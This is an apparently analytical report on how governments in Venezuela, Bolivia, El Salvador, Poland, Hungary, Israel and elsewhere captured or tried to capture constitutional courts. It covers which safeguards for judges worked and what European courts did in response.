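US forces seized Maduro early on 3 January 2026. That same day the constitutional chamber ordered Vice-President Delcy Rodríguez to take over as acting president, though no one had brought a case.

The vice-president hardly needed the order, because under Venezuela's constitution she automatically stands in when the president is temporarily absent (Hernández, *Constitutional Authoritarian Populism in Venezuela after Maduro*, 2026). But the constitution also sets time limits for every kind of absence, which give the following election deadlines (Caracas Chronicles, *What the Venezuelan Constitution Says When the President is Absent*, 2026).

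| How the absence counts | What the constitution requires | Last day for an election |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent from the start | An election within 30 days | 2 February 2026 |
| Temporary, without an extension | 90 days, then an election within 30 | 3 May 2026 |
| Temporary, with one extension by the Assembly | Up to 180 days, then an election within 30 | 2 August 2026 |
| "Forced", the chamber's term | Nothing, because the term is not in the constitution | None |

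The order the Tribunal Supremo de Justicia issued that day is carefully vague. The judges wrote that the constitution did not literally foresee Maduro's capture. They based Rodríguez's authority on the articles about temporary absence, but said they were not deciding whether the absence was temporary or permanent. They left that to other state bodies and set no deadline. They sent the order to Rodríguez, the defence council, the military command and the Assembly, but not to the election council.

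The best defence of the ruling is that a country under attack needs to know at once who commands its army, and that judges acting within hours should decide no more than they must. That could justify leaving the question open for a few weeks, but it is a poor reason to leave it open for most of a year. The chamber had done something similar in January 2013, when Chávez lay ill in Cuba and it let Maduro, then vice-president, run the government without declaring the presidency vacant.

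The constitution's wording also left some room for argument. Caracas Chronicles reads the constitution's list of permanent absences as examples, so imprisonment abroad could also count. Hernández reads the list as closed but thinks the Assembly could have declared that Maduro had abandoned his post, so either reading leads to an election.

No election followed. In April Diosdado Cabello, a leader of the ruling party, said a vote would come "when the time is right", the EUAA records. Lombardi's *Delcy Rodríguez como encargada del régimen acentúa la crisis institucional en Venezuela* reports that jurists argued in July that the 180 days had run out and Rodríguez had to call an election. In September neither she nor Donald Trump thought an election was feasible soon, according to Aristegui Noticias' *¿Habrá elecciones en Venezuela?* (2026). On 29 October she still gave no date and called herself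 the right person to lead the transition, according to MercoPress' *I am the right person* (2026).

A long enough delay could remove the need for an early election. If a president permanently leaves office in the last two years of the six-year term, the vice-president serves out the rest. Maduro's term began in January 2025, so a friendly court might accept a declaration of permanent absence in 2029 and let Rodríguez stay until 2031. That reading would be strained, because Maduro actually left in the first year of the term, but this chamber has accepted more strained readings.

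### Bolivia removes a term limit

Bolivia's president Evo Morales tried both forms of abusive review in turn. He wanted to run in 2019 for a fourth consecutive term, which the 2009 constitution, written during his presidency, did not allow. In 2015 the constitutional court approved the easiest route for amending the constitution, but this still required a referendum, which Morales narrowly lost in February 2016.

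Morales's allies then went back to the court with a different argument. In November 2017 the judges held that term limits violated the human right to take part in politics and that international human rights law outranked the constitution, so they should disregard the limits. Bolivians elect these judges, but from lists drawn up by Congress, which Morales's party dominated. Four of the seven judges elected in 2011 had held posts in his administration.

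The Organization of American States asked the Venice Commission to examine the legal argument, and the commission found no support in international law for a right to re-election. It considered term limits a reasonable safeguard against a president staying in office indefinitely.

Morales ran in 2019 and claimed victory, but resigned that November after protests over the count and pressure from the military. Bolivia's constitutional court reversed its position in December 2023, when his rival Luis Arce was president, and held that nobody has a right to indefinite re-election. The later ruling is better law, but it is hard to trust a court whose rulings shift with the balance of power each time.

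### El Salvador, 2021 to 2025

El Salvador's new Legislative Assembly, in which President Nayib Bukele's party held a two-thirds majority, first met on 1 May 2021. That night it dismissed all five judges of the Constitutional Chamber, who had struck down some of his pandemic measures. The constitution allows judges to be dismissed only for causes already set out in law. The judges ruled that their own removal was unconstitutional, but the Assembly ignored them and appointed five replacements, whom police escorted into the court building.

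Four months later, on 3 September, the replacements ruled on re-election. The constitution barred anyone who had been president during the "immediately preceding" term from standing. In 2014 the chamber had taken this to mean that a president must wait ten years before returning. The new judges counted from the date of the candidacy instead. Bukele would register during his 2019–2024 term, so the preceding term was 2014–2019, when someone else was president. On this reading the ban did not apply to the sitting president, the person it most obviously described. The judges asked only that he step aside six months before the new term began.

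They also ordered the election authority to accept such candidates, and it said it would comply. Bukele took leave in late 2023 and won the February 2024 election with about 85% of the vote.

The court had done something that the Assembly could not lawfully do. Amendments needed the approval of two successive assemblies, and the constitution barred any amendment to its rules on alternation in the presidency. In January 2025 the Assembly changed the procedure so that a single assembly could amend the constitution with three quarters of the votes. On 31 July it used this procedure to abolish the limit on re-election. It also lengthened presidential terms from five years to six, dropped the second round of presidential elections and brought the next election forward to 2027.

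Bukele replied to critics that most rich countries let their head of government run for re-election without limit. This is true of prime ministers, but a parliament can dismiss them at any time. Bukele was also popular, and would probably have won any fair election he was allowed to enter. But the ban on re-election was meant for popular presidents too, since unpopular ones rarely win a second term.

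### Poland: serving the government or agreeing with it

Two rulings by Poland's captured Tribunal are harder to classify. One, issued on 22 October 2020, held that the law could not permit abortion for severe foetal impairment. This removed the ground for 1,074 of the 1,110 legal abortions performed in Polish hospitals the year before.

Those who think the Tribunal was serving the government point out that 119 members of parliament, mostly from Law and Justice, had asked for the ruling. The party had backed away from similar bills since mass protests in 2016, and the judges now gave its conservative wing the result without a parliamentary vote. Sadurski had already called the Tribunal a "government enabler" in 2018.

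But judges who sincerely opposed abortion could have reached the same result. In 1997 an independent Tribunal had annulled a law that allowed abortion for women in hardship, also on the ground that the constitution protects life before birth. The 2020 ruling also did the government little good. Huge protests followed, and ministers delayed publishing the ruling until 27 January 2021. Piotr Pszczółkowski, whom Law and Justice had elected to the Tribunal in December 2015, dissented.

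Both explanations can be true. A party that picks judges for their convictions rarely needs to tell them how to rule, and it may regret the rulings that follow from those convictions.

The Tribunal's ruling of 7 October 2021 served the government more directly, by giving it a constitutional reason to resist the EU's Court of Justice. Prime Minister Mateusz Morawiecki had asked whether parts of the EU treaties conflicted with the Polish constitution, while the EU court was ruling against his party's changes to Poland's courts. The Tribunal said that they did, insofar as they let Polish judges question the appointment of other judges.

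Defenders of the Polish ruling replied that many national courts claim final authority over their own constitutions. Poland's Tribunal had done so in 2005, and in 2020 Germany's constitutional court had refused to follow an EU ruling on the European Central Bank. But the German judges objected to a single decision about bond purchases, while the Polish ruling challenged articles of the EU treaties. Nor had any German government asked the judges to protect its own changes to the judiciary.

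### Telling an abusive ruling from a wrong one

Landau and Dixon count a ruling as abusive only if it harms the democratic core and was intended to do so. The harm requirement alone excludes many bad rulings. They do not count *Bush v. Gore*, which stopped the Florida recount in the 2000 US presidential election, because it settled one election without tilting later ones. This holds even if the judges wanted George W. Bush to win. By the same standard, Poland's abortion ruling was not abusive, whatever its motive.

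It is harder to establish whether judges intend to harm democracy. They may do so because they think the legal text requires it, because they give way in one case to save the court for a more important one, or because they misjudge the consequences. Between 2005 and 2015, Thailand's constitutional judges annulled an election, removed three prime ministers and disqualified the largest party, which helped prepare the way for military rule. Some scholars call this a judicial coup, while others think the judges sincerely saw the populist Thaksin Shinawatra as the greater danger.

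Because judges rarely admit to bad faith, Landau and Dixon look for outward signs of it, such as recent interference with the court's membership, strange procedure, a break with the court's own precedents, or a doctrine turned against its purpose. The Nicaraguan Supreme Court's 2009 decision to remove the presidential term limit showed several of these signs. The court's president formally announced the vote after working hours, when only President Daniel Ortega's allies knew to stay. Substitutes replaced the three opposition judges on the six-member panel, which voted unanimously.

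Costa Rica's court had also struck down a term limit, in 2003, with similarly poor reasoning. But the ruling left a ban on consecutive terms in place, and no one was dismantling the country's other checks, so Landau and Dixon do not call it abusive.

They admit that a skilful court will hide its motives behind orthodox reasoning. The signs therefore expose clumsy judges more reliably than skilful ones.

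Tushnet agrees that intent is the right test but doubts that anyone can apply it without taking sides. A party that wins on a promise of big changes may honestly believe that judges appointed by its discredited predecessors will obstruct it, and that it has only one term to deliver. Outsiders judging its legal arguments rely mostly on local experts, who tend to oppose it. The leading account of Chávez's constitutional changes, for example, is by Brewer Carías, whom Venezuela prosecuted over the failed coup of 2002, though he denied taking part. Tushnet also notes that Landau and Dixon excuse Costa Rica partly because of what else was happening there. He suspects that people call a constitutional change abusive when they find the government's whole programme unacceptable.

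Others dispute what counts as abusive review. Sanford Levinson, an American legal scholar, argues in *Assessing “Abusive Constitutionalism”* (2021) that it is a fallacy to regard even the US constitution as democratic, which makes it unclear whether some courts have a democracy to damage. Gardbaum, of the University of California, Los Angeles, suggests that independent courts can also commit abusive review, and that American courts arguably already do. If he is right, proof that a government captured a court is useful evidence of abuse, but abuse can occur without capture.

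Landau and Dixon answer the charge of partisanship mainly by defining the core narrowly, so that it leaves out disputes about taxes, abortion or immigration. They also advise foreign observers to treat a ruling like a politician's act only when the harm is clear and the context, reasoning and procedure all strongly suggest intent.

This answers much of Tushnet's objection. Examining what else a government is doing need not mean judging its policies, since we can establish whether a president controls the election commission without deciding whether his welfare programme is any good. The strongest cases also depend little on hostile experts. Anyone can check that the Venezuelan ruling of January 2026 sets no deadline, and that El Salvador's replacement judges ruled on re-election four months after their predecessors were dismissed.

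Poland's ruling on EU law is open to dispute under this test. The government controlled the Tribunal, and the ruling protected the government's control of other courts. But the harm to elections was indirect, and part of the ruling's reasoning had a respectable history.

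## Which protections slowed capture and which failed

The governments of Hungary, Poland and Venezuela all got around written protections for judges. But looking only at captured courts makes such protections seem weaker than they are, because it leaves out cases where they deterred an attack, which are rarely written about. Studies that compare many countries, including ones where the government didn't attack the courts, partly correct for this.

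### Evidence from many countries

In 2014 Melton and Ginsburg, in *Does De Jure Judicial Independence Really Matter?*, compared what constitutions promise judges with how independently judges act in practice. Earlier studies had disagreed about whether the two are related at all. Melton and Ginsburg looked at six promises:

- a statement that the courts are independent
- life tenure
- salaries that politicians cannot reduce
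- appointment by a judicial council or by at least two separate actors
- removal only by a legislative supermajority or with the agreement of two bodies
- removal only for stated causes, such as crimes or misconduct

Only the rules on choosing and removing judges were associated with more independence in practice, and they worked in combination. Either kind of rule can fail on its own: appointment rules did not help El Salvador's judges once the assembly had dismissed them. Hungary's judges were hard to dismiss, but that protected the governing party's nominees just as much as other judges.

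The effect was strongest in authoritarian regimes and where something else already checked the executive. This is likely because judges in settled democracies are mostly independent whatever the constitution says, so good rules add less there.

Governments that respect courts probably also write better rules, so the rules themselves might do nothing. Two of these results count against that explanation. Guarantees of salary and tenure were not associated with independence, though respectful governments would write those clauses too. Authoritarian governments are also unlikely to leave judges alone out of respect. Neither point is conclusive, since a country's history could have shaped both its constitution and its judges.

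Newer statistical work mostly looks at attacks on courts rather than at written rules. Much of the data comes from V-Dem, a research institute in Sweden that measures over 600 attributes of democracy with help from more than 4,200 scholars and other experts (*Democracy Report 2026*). *When Do Courts Resist?* explains that these attributes include court packing, purges of judges and the independence of the highest court, but that researchers still lack a good measure of courts that withstand an attack.

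Tiede (2024), in *Judicial Backsliding … and resurgence*, tracked the same three measures in electoral democracies from 1990 to 2021. Packing worsened significantly in 27 countries and purges in 49, while high-court independence fell significantly in 36. The dates fit the best-known cases, with packing starting in Hungary in 2011, in Poland in 2015 and in El Salvador in 2021. But the list also shows some kind of deterioration in Uruguay in 2013 and Germany in 2021, which suggests that a shift in expert opinion can look like an attack on the courts.

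These figures support the view that courts become targets once other checks have weakened. Attacks were also more likely under populist leaders, and this link was nearly twice as strong for packing as for purges. *The Global Assault on the Judiciary* (Haggard and Tiede, 2024) reports the same pattern for 98 countries over 31 years, but the two studies share an author and use similar data, so this is hardly independent confirmation.

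Whether the executive's party controlled the legislature made no significant difference to when attacks began. But *The Anatomy of Backsliding*, published by Political Violence at a Glance, reports that control of the legislature was pivotal in almost every case of backsliding it covers, with Brazil the main exception. These findings can both be right, because most governments that successfully attack a court have a legislative majority, but many governments with a majority never attack one.

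Tiede's method partly avoids the problem of respectful governments because it tracks changes within countries over time and adjusts for national income and populist leadership. However, it does not test written rules. A weakened parliament may also predict an attack on the court without causing it, if both are steps in the same plan.

### Parties that expect to lose

Tom Ginsburg's insurance theory, which Versteeg summarises, explains why a party in power might protect judges who rule against it. A party that expects to lose office some day has reason to accept unwelcome rulings now, because an independent court can later protect it from its successors.

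The reasoning can be written as a simple inequality. Let p be the chance that the party will be out of power, C the cost of an independent court while it governs, and L the harm such a court would spare it in opposition. Protecting the court is worthwhile if

pL > (1 − p)C, or equivalently p > C / (C + L)

If the court would help the party three times as much in opposition as it would hurt the party in government, the party has reason to protect the court whenever its chance of being out of power exceeds 25%. A dominant party that sees almost no chance of losing power has no such reason.

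Hungary in 2010 fits this prediction. So does Germany in December 2024, when parties that saw the far-right AfD rising in the polls wrote protections for the constitutional court into the constitution. Poland fits badly. Law and Justice had lost power once, in 2007, and it won its 2015 majority with only 37% of the vote. Under the theory, it had good reason to want an independent court, yet it attacked the Tribunal within weeks.

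One explanation is that a party can change its own chance of losing an election. Capturing the court and then the election commission makes a loss less likely, so the party may prefer to reduce the risk instead of insuring against it.

Parties that want courts as insurance against losing power also may not appoint neutral judges, as the last-minute appointments by Poland's Civic Platform and Venezuela's outgoing assembly showed in 2015. The insurance theory explains fairly well why parties on their way out care about courts, but it is less good at predicting whether they will leave behind an independent one.

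Versteeg infers from the theory that if judges never protect the losing side, their court is useless as insurance and can expect retaliation when that side returns to power.

### Two-thirds votes

When appointing a judge requires two thirds of parliament, how broad the agreement must be depends on the electoral system, because most systems give the largest party a bigger share of seats than of votes. Dividing the party's seat share by its vote share gives its seat bonus. Dividing two thirds by that bonus gives the share of the vote that would have been enough for the party to appoint judges alone.

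| Election | Winner's votes | Winner's seats | Seat bonus | Vote share needed for two thirds of seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary, 2010 | 53% | 68% | 1.28 | 52% |
| Poland, 2015 | 37% | 51% | 1.38 | 48% |
| Venezuela, 1999 constituent assembly | 60% | 95% | 1.58 | 42% |

The figures in the last column are rough, since the bonus changes as a party grows. But they show why the rule failed in Hungary, where a party could win two thirds of the seats with only about half of the votes. In 2026 Hungary's voters gave the same power to another party, Tisza. It won 141 of 199 seats (71%), eight more than it needs to appoint judges or amend the constitution alone.

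The two-thirds rule would have protected the court more in Poland, where a simple majority elects the judges. Two thirds of the Sejm is 307 votes, and Law and Justice had 235, so it could not have filled any seat alone in December 2015. The rule would also have stopped Civic Platform from filling five seats that October.

The drawback of a two-thirds rule is that just over a third of the members can keep a seat empty. *Protecting the Guardians* (da Cruz and Trubek, 2026) describes how German researchers foresaw this in the state of Thuringia, where the AfD had become the strongest party and could use such a minority to block judicial appointments. Who gets to fill the seats after a deadlock then matters more than the two-thirds rule, as it did with Venezuela's election council.

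### Staggered terms

Staggering judges' terms works only if the vacancies are spread out. In Poland, a third of the seats on the Constitutional Tribunal fell vacant within five weeks in late 2015, just after an election, which gave both the outgoing and incoming parliaments some reason to claim the same seats.

Even so, staggered terms slowed Law and Justice down. After fourteen months it was still one judge short of a majority, and it had to spend that time obstructing the Tribunal in public.

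Staggered terms only delay capture, because a party that keeps winning elections will eventually appoint a majority of the judges. Law and Justice governed Poland for eight years, which would have been long enough to capture the Constitutional Tribunal even if its judges' terms had been perfectly staggered.

### A fixed number of seats

A constitution that fixes the size of the court stops an ordinary majority from adding judges. Versteeg notes that the constitutions of the American states of Arizona and Georgia did not set an exact number. In 2016 Arizona's legislature enlarged the state supreme court from five justices to seven, and Georgia's enlarged its court from seven to nine. The Republican majorities in both legislatures cited a growing workload, while Democrats called both changes court packing.

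Georgia's constitution did set a maximum, however. Some years earlier, legislators had wanted thirteen justices, which required a constitutional amendment. When the amendment stalled, they fell back on a plan for nine, which the constitution allowed. The limit kept the enlargement to two seats instead of six.

Germany closed a similar gap in December 2024. An ordinary statute had set the number of judges on its constitutional court, so a simple majority could have changed it. The Bundestag voted 600 to 69 to write into the constitution the number of judges, the court's division into two senates, the single twelve-year term, the retirement age and the binding force of rulings. Changing any of these now takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

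An ordinary law still sets the two-thirds vote required to choose a judge, and da Cruz and Trubek count this among the reform's gaps. A simple majority could therefore abolish the requirement and fill each vacancy on its own as it arose. No hostile majority has yet tested the new protections.

Fixing a court's size also does not prevent the other methods of packing that Kosař and Šipulová describe. Law and Justice packed Poland's Tribunal without adding a sixteenth judge.

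### Sharing out the nominations

Colombia divides the choice of its nine constitutional judges among several institutions. The Senate elects each judge to a single eight-year term from a list of three candidates. The president draws up the lists for three seats, the Supreme Court for three and the highest administrative court for three. Even if all three judges from the president's lists were loyal, the president would need two of the other six for a majority.

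In February 2010, Colombia's Constitutional Court stopped a referendum sought by Álvaro Uribe, a popular president, on letting him run for a third term. The court had allowed his first re-election five years earlier. *Overruling the Executive* (Garcia-Holgado, 2025) reports that five of the nine judges held that a third term would undermine checks and balances and electoral competition. Uribe accepted the ruling and left office that August.

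The timing of appointments helps to explain their concern. A third term would have given Uribe twelve years in office, while judges served eight, so he could have drawn up the candidate lists for every seat filled from the president's lists at least once, and for some twice.

The design does not explain everything, because Uribe's allies were strong in the Senate and could pick the friendliest name on any list. Garcia-Holgado partly credits opposition parties, which delayed the referendum bill and exposed irregularities in the funding of the petition behind it. That let the judges object to the procedure as well as the substance, and procedural objections are easier to defend to a president's supporters.

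Colombia's judges also had to block a constitutional amendment, a power that courts can abuse. Venezuela's judges used a similar argument in 2016 to stop an amendment that would have shortened the president's term. It is fairer to distinguish the two rulings by their effects than by their legal reasoning. The Colombian ruling kept a limit on the sitting president, while the Venezuelan one protected the president from a shorter term.

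### Israel, 2023 to 2026

Israel had few of these protections. Its parliament, the Knesset, has one chamber, and a simple majority can amend most of the Basic Laws that serve as its constitution. On 4 January 2023 Justice Minister Yariv Levin announced a plan that would have given politicians more say over judicial appointments and stopped the Supreme Court from striking down Basic Laws. It would also have sharply limited the court's power over ordinary laws and let the Knesset override its rulings (Zimuky, 2026, *Four years on, Levin’s judicial overhaul leaves Israel divided*).

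Israel did divide the power to appoint judges. A nine-member committee chose them, and appointments to the Supreme Court needed seven votes. Three of the members were Supreme Court justices, so they could block a candidate by voting together. Levin proposed a bill to end this veto, but Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu suspended it in March 2023 after mass protests and a general strike.

The justices then vetoed Levin's two preferred candidates, legal scholars who had never served as judges. Levin refused to work under the old rules, and no one joined the Supreme Court during his tenure. The veto kept the government from packing the court but let it shrink, and by June 2026 only eleven of its fifteen seats were filled.

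The Knesset passed one part of the plan in July 2023, an amendment that barred courts from annulling government decisions for being extremely unreasonable. The Supreme Court struck it down in January 2024 by eight votes to seven, the first time it had annulled part of a Basic Law. By then the war in Gaza had put much of the dispute on hold.

In March 2025 the coalition changed the committee after all, with an amendment that replaced the bar association's two representatives with lawyers chosen by politicians and removed the justices' veto over Supreme Court appointments. The Jerusalem Post's *Knesset defends judicial appointments law in High Court filing* reports the Knesset's argument that greater public trust and a more diverse bench could justify lower professional standards.

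The new rules also had a safeguard that Hungary's lacked, requiring each Supreme Court appointment to get at least one vote from the coalition's side and one from the opposition's. But politicians could now agree on an appointment without any judge's consent. All eleven justices questioned the change at a hearing in June 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *High Court raises concerns over biased judges after committee overhaul*.

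Israeli voters denied Netanyahu's bloc a majority before anyone joined the Supreme Court under the new rules. In the election on 27 October 2026, his bloc won 53 seats and its opponents won 67, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israel's Knesset advances bills repealing Netanyahu’s judicial overhaul laws*. His opponents have not formed a government, because most of their leaders refuse to govern with the Arab parties that hold 19 of the 67 seats. They can still pass laws while Netanyahu stays on as caretaker.

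On 30 November the Knesset voted 60 to 4 in a first reading to restore the old committee. The bill must still pass two more votes, according to the Jerusalem Post's *Bill to repeal Judicial Selection Committee changes passes first reading*. Levin calls the repeal corrupt because, he says, it would bring back bar representatives with conflicts of interest. The bill's sponsors are giving up influence over judges that they might soon have had. Insurance theory would predict this, because no government has been formed and their majority is fragile.

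### Rulings that carry themselves out

Courts mostly depend on the government to carry out their rulings, and Versteeg points out that this includes rulings against attacks on the courts themselves.

The Israeli court could carry out some of its rulings itself, but others depended on the justice minister. When it annulled the ban on reviewing unreasonable decisions, judges could start reviewing them again. The Jerusalem Post's *Levin must cooperate with Isaac Amit, High Court rules* describes a June 2026 judgment that the justice minister, Levin, had to work with the court's president on matters that needed them both. These included appointments, but the judges could not do Levin's part themselves, and a month later the seats were still empty.

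Kenya's Supreme Court annulled a presidential election on 1 September 2017, by four votes to two. The election commission had declared President Uhuru Kenyatta the winner but had not given the court full access to its computer servers. The annulment took effect without anyone else having to enforce it, because Kenyatta could not begin a new term without a valid result and the constitution required another election within 60 days.

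But the judges could not run that election themselves, and the same commission ran it. The opposition candidate, Raila Odinga, withdrew because he thought too little had changed. The day before the vote, the court was due to hear a request to postpone it, but only two of the seven judges appeared, three short of a quorum. Kenyatta won with 98% of the vote on a low turnout.

Kenyatta had called the judges crooks, but he obeyed them. He had good reason to think he would win again, so obeying carried little risk. Malawi's president had more to lose when judges annulled his re-election in February 2020. The judges came to court under military escort, the rerun took place, and he lost.

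Judges can also give up powers that no one has attacked. Steuer (2026) argues that Slovakia's Constitutional Court, which has strong formal powers, has imposed limits on itself that may make it harder for the court to resist the government that took office in 2023.

### Rules or politics

Israel's experience supports the view that party competition, street protest and the loyalty of officials matter more than constitutional design. A simple majority could have rewritten most of the rules in 2023, but protesters stopped it. Hungary's constitution had more formal safeguards, and they failed within three years.

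Garcia-Holgado supports this argument with a careful study of Argentina between 2007 and 2015, based on 125 interviews and over a thousand newspaper articles. President Cristina Kirchner was popular, her party dominated the legislature, and the country's courts had been weak for decades. In 2013 she passed a law that would have given the governing party a majority on the council that appoints and disciplines lower-court judges. The constitution requires an "equilibrium" on that council, and the Supreme Court struck the law down with one dissent.

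In this account, the judges survived because they and their allies defended each other, and each group protected itself by doing so. The judges blocked measures against the press, newspapers defended the judges, citizens marched, and opposition parties kept the government short of the supermajorities it needed to pack the Supreme Court.

But Garcia-Holgado chose Argentina because its democracy survived, so the case shows how such a coalition can work but not how often it does. Poland also had a coalition, made up of opposition parties, rights groups and the Supreme Court, but it failed, partly because the government's voters did not mind the capture. Versteeg reports that support for Law and Justice rose from 37% at the election to as much as 47% in some polls because of a strong economy and generous welfare programmes.

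A court's ability to resist also depends on whether other officials side with it. Freedom House reports that when El Salvador's court limited detentions during the pandemic, Bukele urged the security forces to ignore it. In Brazil, President Jair Bolsonaro told a crowd in 2021 that he would no longer obey the Supreme Court. But da Cruz and Trubek write that Congress and the state governors confronted him, and the court kept ruling against him and later convicted him. They also relay another explanation, that Bolsonaro's own conduct drove other institutions to the court's side. If that is right, a more tactful president might have isolated the court.

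The political explanation also has a weakness, because design affects the politics. Argentina's opposition could stop the government from packing the Supreme Court only because a rule required a supermajority. Israel's protesters saved a committee whose old voting rule let its judges keep the minister's candidates off the court for more than three years.

How well protections work seems to depend mostly on the size of the government's majority. No domestic rule stopped Fidesz or Bukele's party, which each held two thirds of the seats, and better drafting would probably have changed only the order of events. Governments with smaller majorities had to wait, bargain or openly break the law. In Israel, the delay lasted until an election that the government lost. In Poland, Law and Justice captured the Tribunal almost three years before the next election, which it won.

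## What courts and funders outside the country could do

A party with two thirds of the seats can rewrite the country's constitution, but it needs other countries' agreement to rewrite a treaty. Hungary and Poland have accepted the authority of two courts abroad. The EU's Court of Justice, in Luxembourg, interprets EU law, which all 27 member states have agreed to apply. The European Court of Human Rights, in Strasbourg, hears complaints that a state has violated someone's rights under the European Convention on Human Rights. It belongs to the Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU and has more members.

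Both courts rely on the state to carry out their judgments. If the European Commission, the EU's executive, wins a case and the state does not comply, the Commission can return to court and ask for fines. McCarthy (2026), in *Democratic Mandate, Sovereign Duty*, cites a June 2024 ruling that ordered Hungary to pay €200 million, plus €1 million a day, for ignoring an earlier judgment on asylum.

The European Court of Human Rights can award compensation, and a committee of governments then checks whether the state has dealt with the cause, but the committee cannot impose fines. Few complaints reach a judgment. In 2025 the court dealt with 1,812 applications about Poland and gave judgment on 18 (European Court of Human Rights, *Poland*, 2026).

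### Hungary's older judges

Since 1869 Hungarian judges had been able to serve until 70. From 1 January 2012 the new constitution made them retire at the general pension age, then 62. Halmai (2017), in *The Early Retirement Age of the Hungarian Judges*, counts about 274 judges who had to leave, roughly a tenth of the judiciary. They included four of the five presidents of the appeal courts and 20 of the 74 Supreme Court judges.

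Hungary's own Constitutional Court acted first, annulling the new age limit in July 2012, retroactively from the start of the year. Judges chosen by the governing parties were then still one short of a majority on the court. But the complaints had been waiting for more than a year, and Hungary's president had already dismissed the affected judges. The court held that its ruling could not by itself reinstate them. Orbán said the new system would stay, and the head of the courts' administration told the dismissed judges to sue and said their replacements would keep the posts.

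The European Commission had opened proceedings in January 2012, and the EU court fast-tracked the case. On 6 November the court ruled that Hungary had discriminated against the judges because of their age. The government had said it wanted a common retirement age for public servants and more openings for young lawyers. The court accepted both aims but found the change too abrupt.

The Commission had sued under a directive on discrimination at work, so the EU court did not rule on judicial independence, and the remedy was one for wronged employees. In March 2013 Hungary's parliament let the judges choose between returning with back pay, taking a year's salary, and going on stand-by. Those who had run a court could return to that post only if nobody else had filled it, although the government had told the EU court that new appointments would not affect reinstatement.

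Fifty-six judges returned, about one in five, and most of the leading posts had gone to others. The Commission closed the case on 20 November 2013.

Some judges chose compensation over returning. The European Court of Human Rights' *J.B. and Others v. Hungary* (2018) lists the choices of 81 people, nearly all of them judges, who had also complained to Strasbourg: 52 took compensation, 28 returned and one went on stand-by. The low number of returns therefore overstates how many judges the government kept out. But most courts kept their new presidents, and Halmai thinks replacing the old ones was part of the government's purpose.

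### The removal of András Baka

András Baka, the president of Hungary's Supreme Court, had criticised the government's changes to the courts. He was too young for the new age limit to affect him. The new constitution renamed the court the Kúria, though its work hardly changed, and ended his term on 1 January 2012, three and a half years early.

His removal was written into the constitution, so no Hungarian court would hear his case. His deputy was removed by an ordinary statute and could challenge it in the Constitutional Court, but lost by eight votes to seven.

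Baka took his case to the court in Strasbourg, where he had been a judge for 17 years. A panel ruled for him in May 2014. The government had the case referred to the court's Grand Chamber, which ruled for him again on 23 June 2016. It found that Hungary had denied him access to a court and violated his freedom of expression. His term would have ended a year before that ruling. He received some compensation but did not get his post back.

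The European Court of Human Rights has a procedure for ordering a state to repeal a rule that will keep producing violations. Halmai explains that it would have been useless here because the rule applied to one man on one day and then ceased to exist. Baka returned to high office, as Hungary's president, only after voters removed Orbán in 2026.

### Two European courts and the Polish Tribunal

The Strasbourg court first ruled on Poland's Constitutional Tribunal in *Xero Flor v. Poland*, on 7 May 2021. Xero Flor, a company that grew turf, had asked the Tribunal to review the rules on compensation for damage by wild animals. The panel that dismissed its complaint included Mariusz Muszyński, one of three judges whose appointments in December 2015 were disputed. The Strasbourg court held that this panel was not a "tribunal established by law". Anyone else who lost before a panel with one of those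 judges could then make the same argument.

The Tribunal responded that November by ruling that the convention's right to a fair trial did not apply to it, and that Strasbourg had no power to examine the election of its members. It had already rejected the EU court's authority in two rulings that year. The first, in July, held that the EU court's temporary orders about Polish courts were not binding. One such order told Poland to suspend a chamber that disciplined judges. The EU court then fined Poland €1 million a day for disobeying that order, and Poland replaced the chamber in 2022.

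In case C-448/23, the Commission challenged both of the Tribunal's 2021 rulings, and it won on every point on 18 December 2025. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that national judges who think the EU has exceeded its powers may refer the question to it but may not decide it themselves (*The Polish Constitutional Court infringed several fundamental principles of EU law*, 2025). It also found that the Tribunal was not an independent and impartial tribunal, because of how the three judges and Julia Przyłębska, its president from 2016, had been appointed. Eight of the 14 judges present had refused to take part in the vote that nominated her.

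By then Poland had a government that agreed with the Commission. Sadurski writes in *The CJEU Versus the Constitutional Tribunal in Poland* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) that the judgment gave the government a new argument, but that the government would struggle to pass new laws. It had already tried to rebuild the Tribunal by statute, but President Duda sent the bill to the Tribunal, which struck it down.

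*Kangaroo Courts and EU Law* (Jaraczewski and Pech, 2026) suggests that the EU court may have made a category error by taking the Tribunal's rulings seriously. But the rulings are difficult to ignore because the president and the opposition did not ignore them.

### The order of May 2026

On 13 March 2026 the Sejm elected six judges to the Tribunal. President Nawrocki swore in only two, saying he doubted that the elections had been lawful. The other four took their oath in parliament on 9 April, but the Tribunal's president, Bogdan Święczkowski, would not let them start work.

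The four judges applied to the European Court of Human Rights, which can issue a temporary order when someone faces an imminent risk of irreparable harm. On 5 May it told Poland to ensure that its authorities "refrain from hindering" the judges from taking up their duties. Notes from Poland's *European court orders Polish constitutional tribunal to accept judges rejected by president* (2026) reports that Tusk said Poland had to obey. The Tribunal's spokeswoman said that the European court could not rule on the country's constitutional structure, and that the four had not first tried the Polish courts.

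A week later the Tribunal ruled that the president need not swear in judges automatically and may hold back in an "extraordinary, objective and unambiguous situation". Boy (2026) points out in *The Decision of the Polish Constitutional Tribunal about the Principles and Procedure* that the Tribunal cited its own judgment of December 2015, which had required the president to swear in judges at once.

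The four were still waiting in late July (Notes from Poland, 2026). They entered the building at the end of October, protected by a government security service. The order could not itself get them inside, but it helped the government justify bringing them in. Szczerbiak notes that the government relied heavily on European rulings to defend its treatment of the Tribunal.

| Case | What happened at home | Decision abroad | Delay | Result |
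|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary's older judges | Lower retirement age, January 2012 | EU court, November 2012 | 10 months | A new law; about one in five returned |
| András Baka | Early end of his term, January 2012 | Strasbourg, June 2016 | 4 years 6 months | Compensation |
| *Xero Flor* | Oaths of the three disputed judges, December 2015 | Strasbourg, May 2021 | 5 years 5 months | The Tribunal rejected the judgment |
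| C-448/23 | The same oaths | EU court, December 2025 | 10 years | The government agreed; the Tribunal carried on |
| Four Polish judges | Refusal to admit them, April 2026 | Strasbourg, May 2026 | About 4 weeks | Still excluded in late July |

What the losing side had to give up to comply mattered more than speed. Hungary's government could pay the retired judges and keep most of the new court presidents. To comply, Poland's Tribunal would have had to disown some of its members and admit judges chosen by its opponents.

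### Withholding money

The EU treaty allows member states to suspend a government's voting rights, but only if all the other governments agree that it has seriously and persistently breached the EU's values. Hungary and Poland each promised to veto action against the other. Withholding money requires fewer governments to agree, and for some funds the Commission largely decides by itself.

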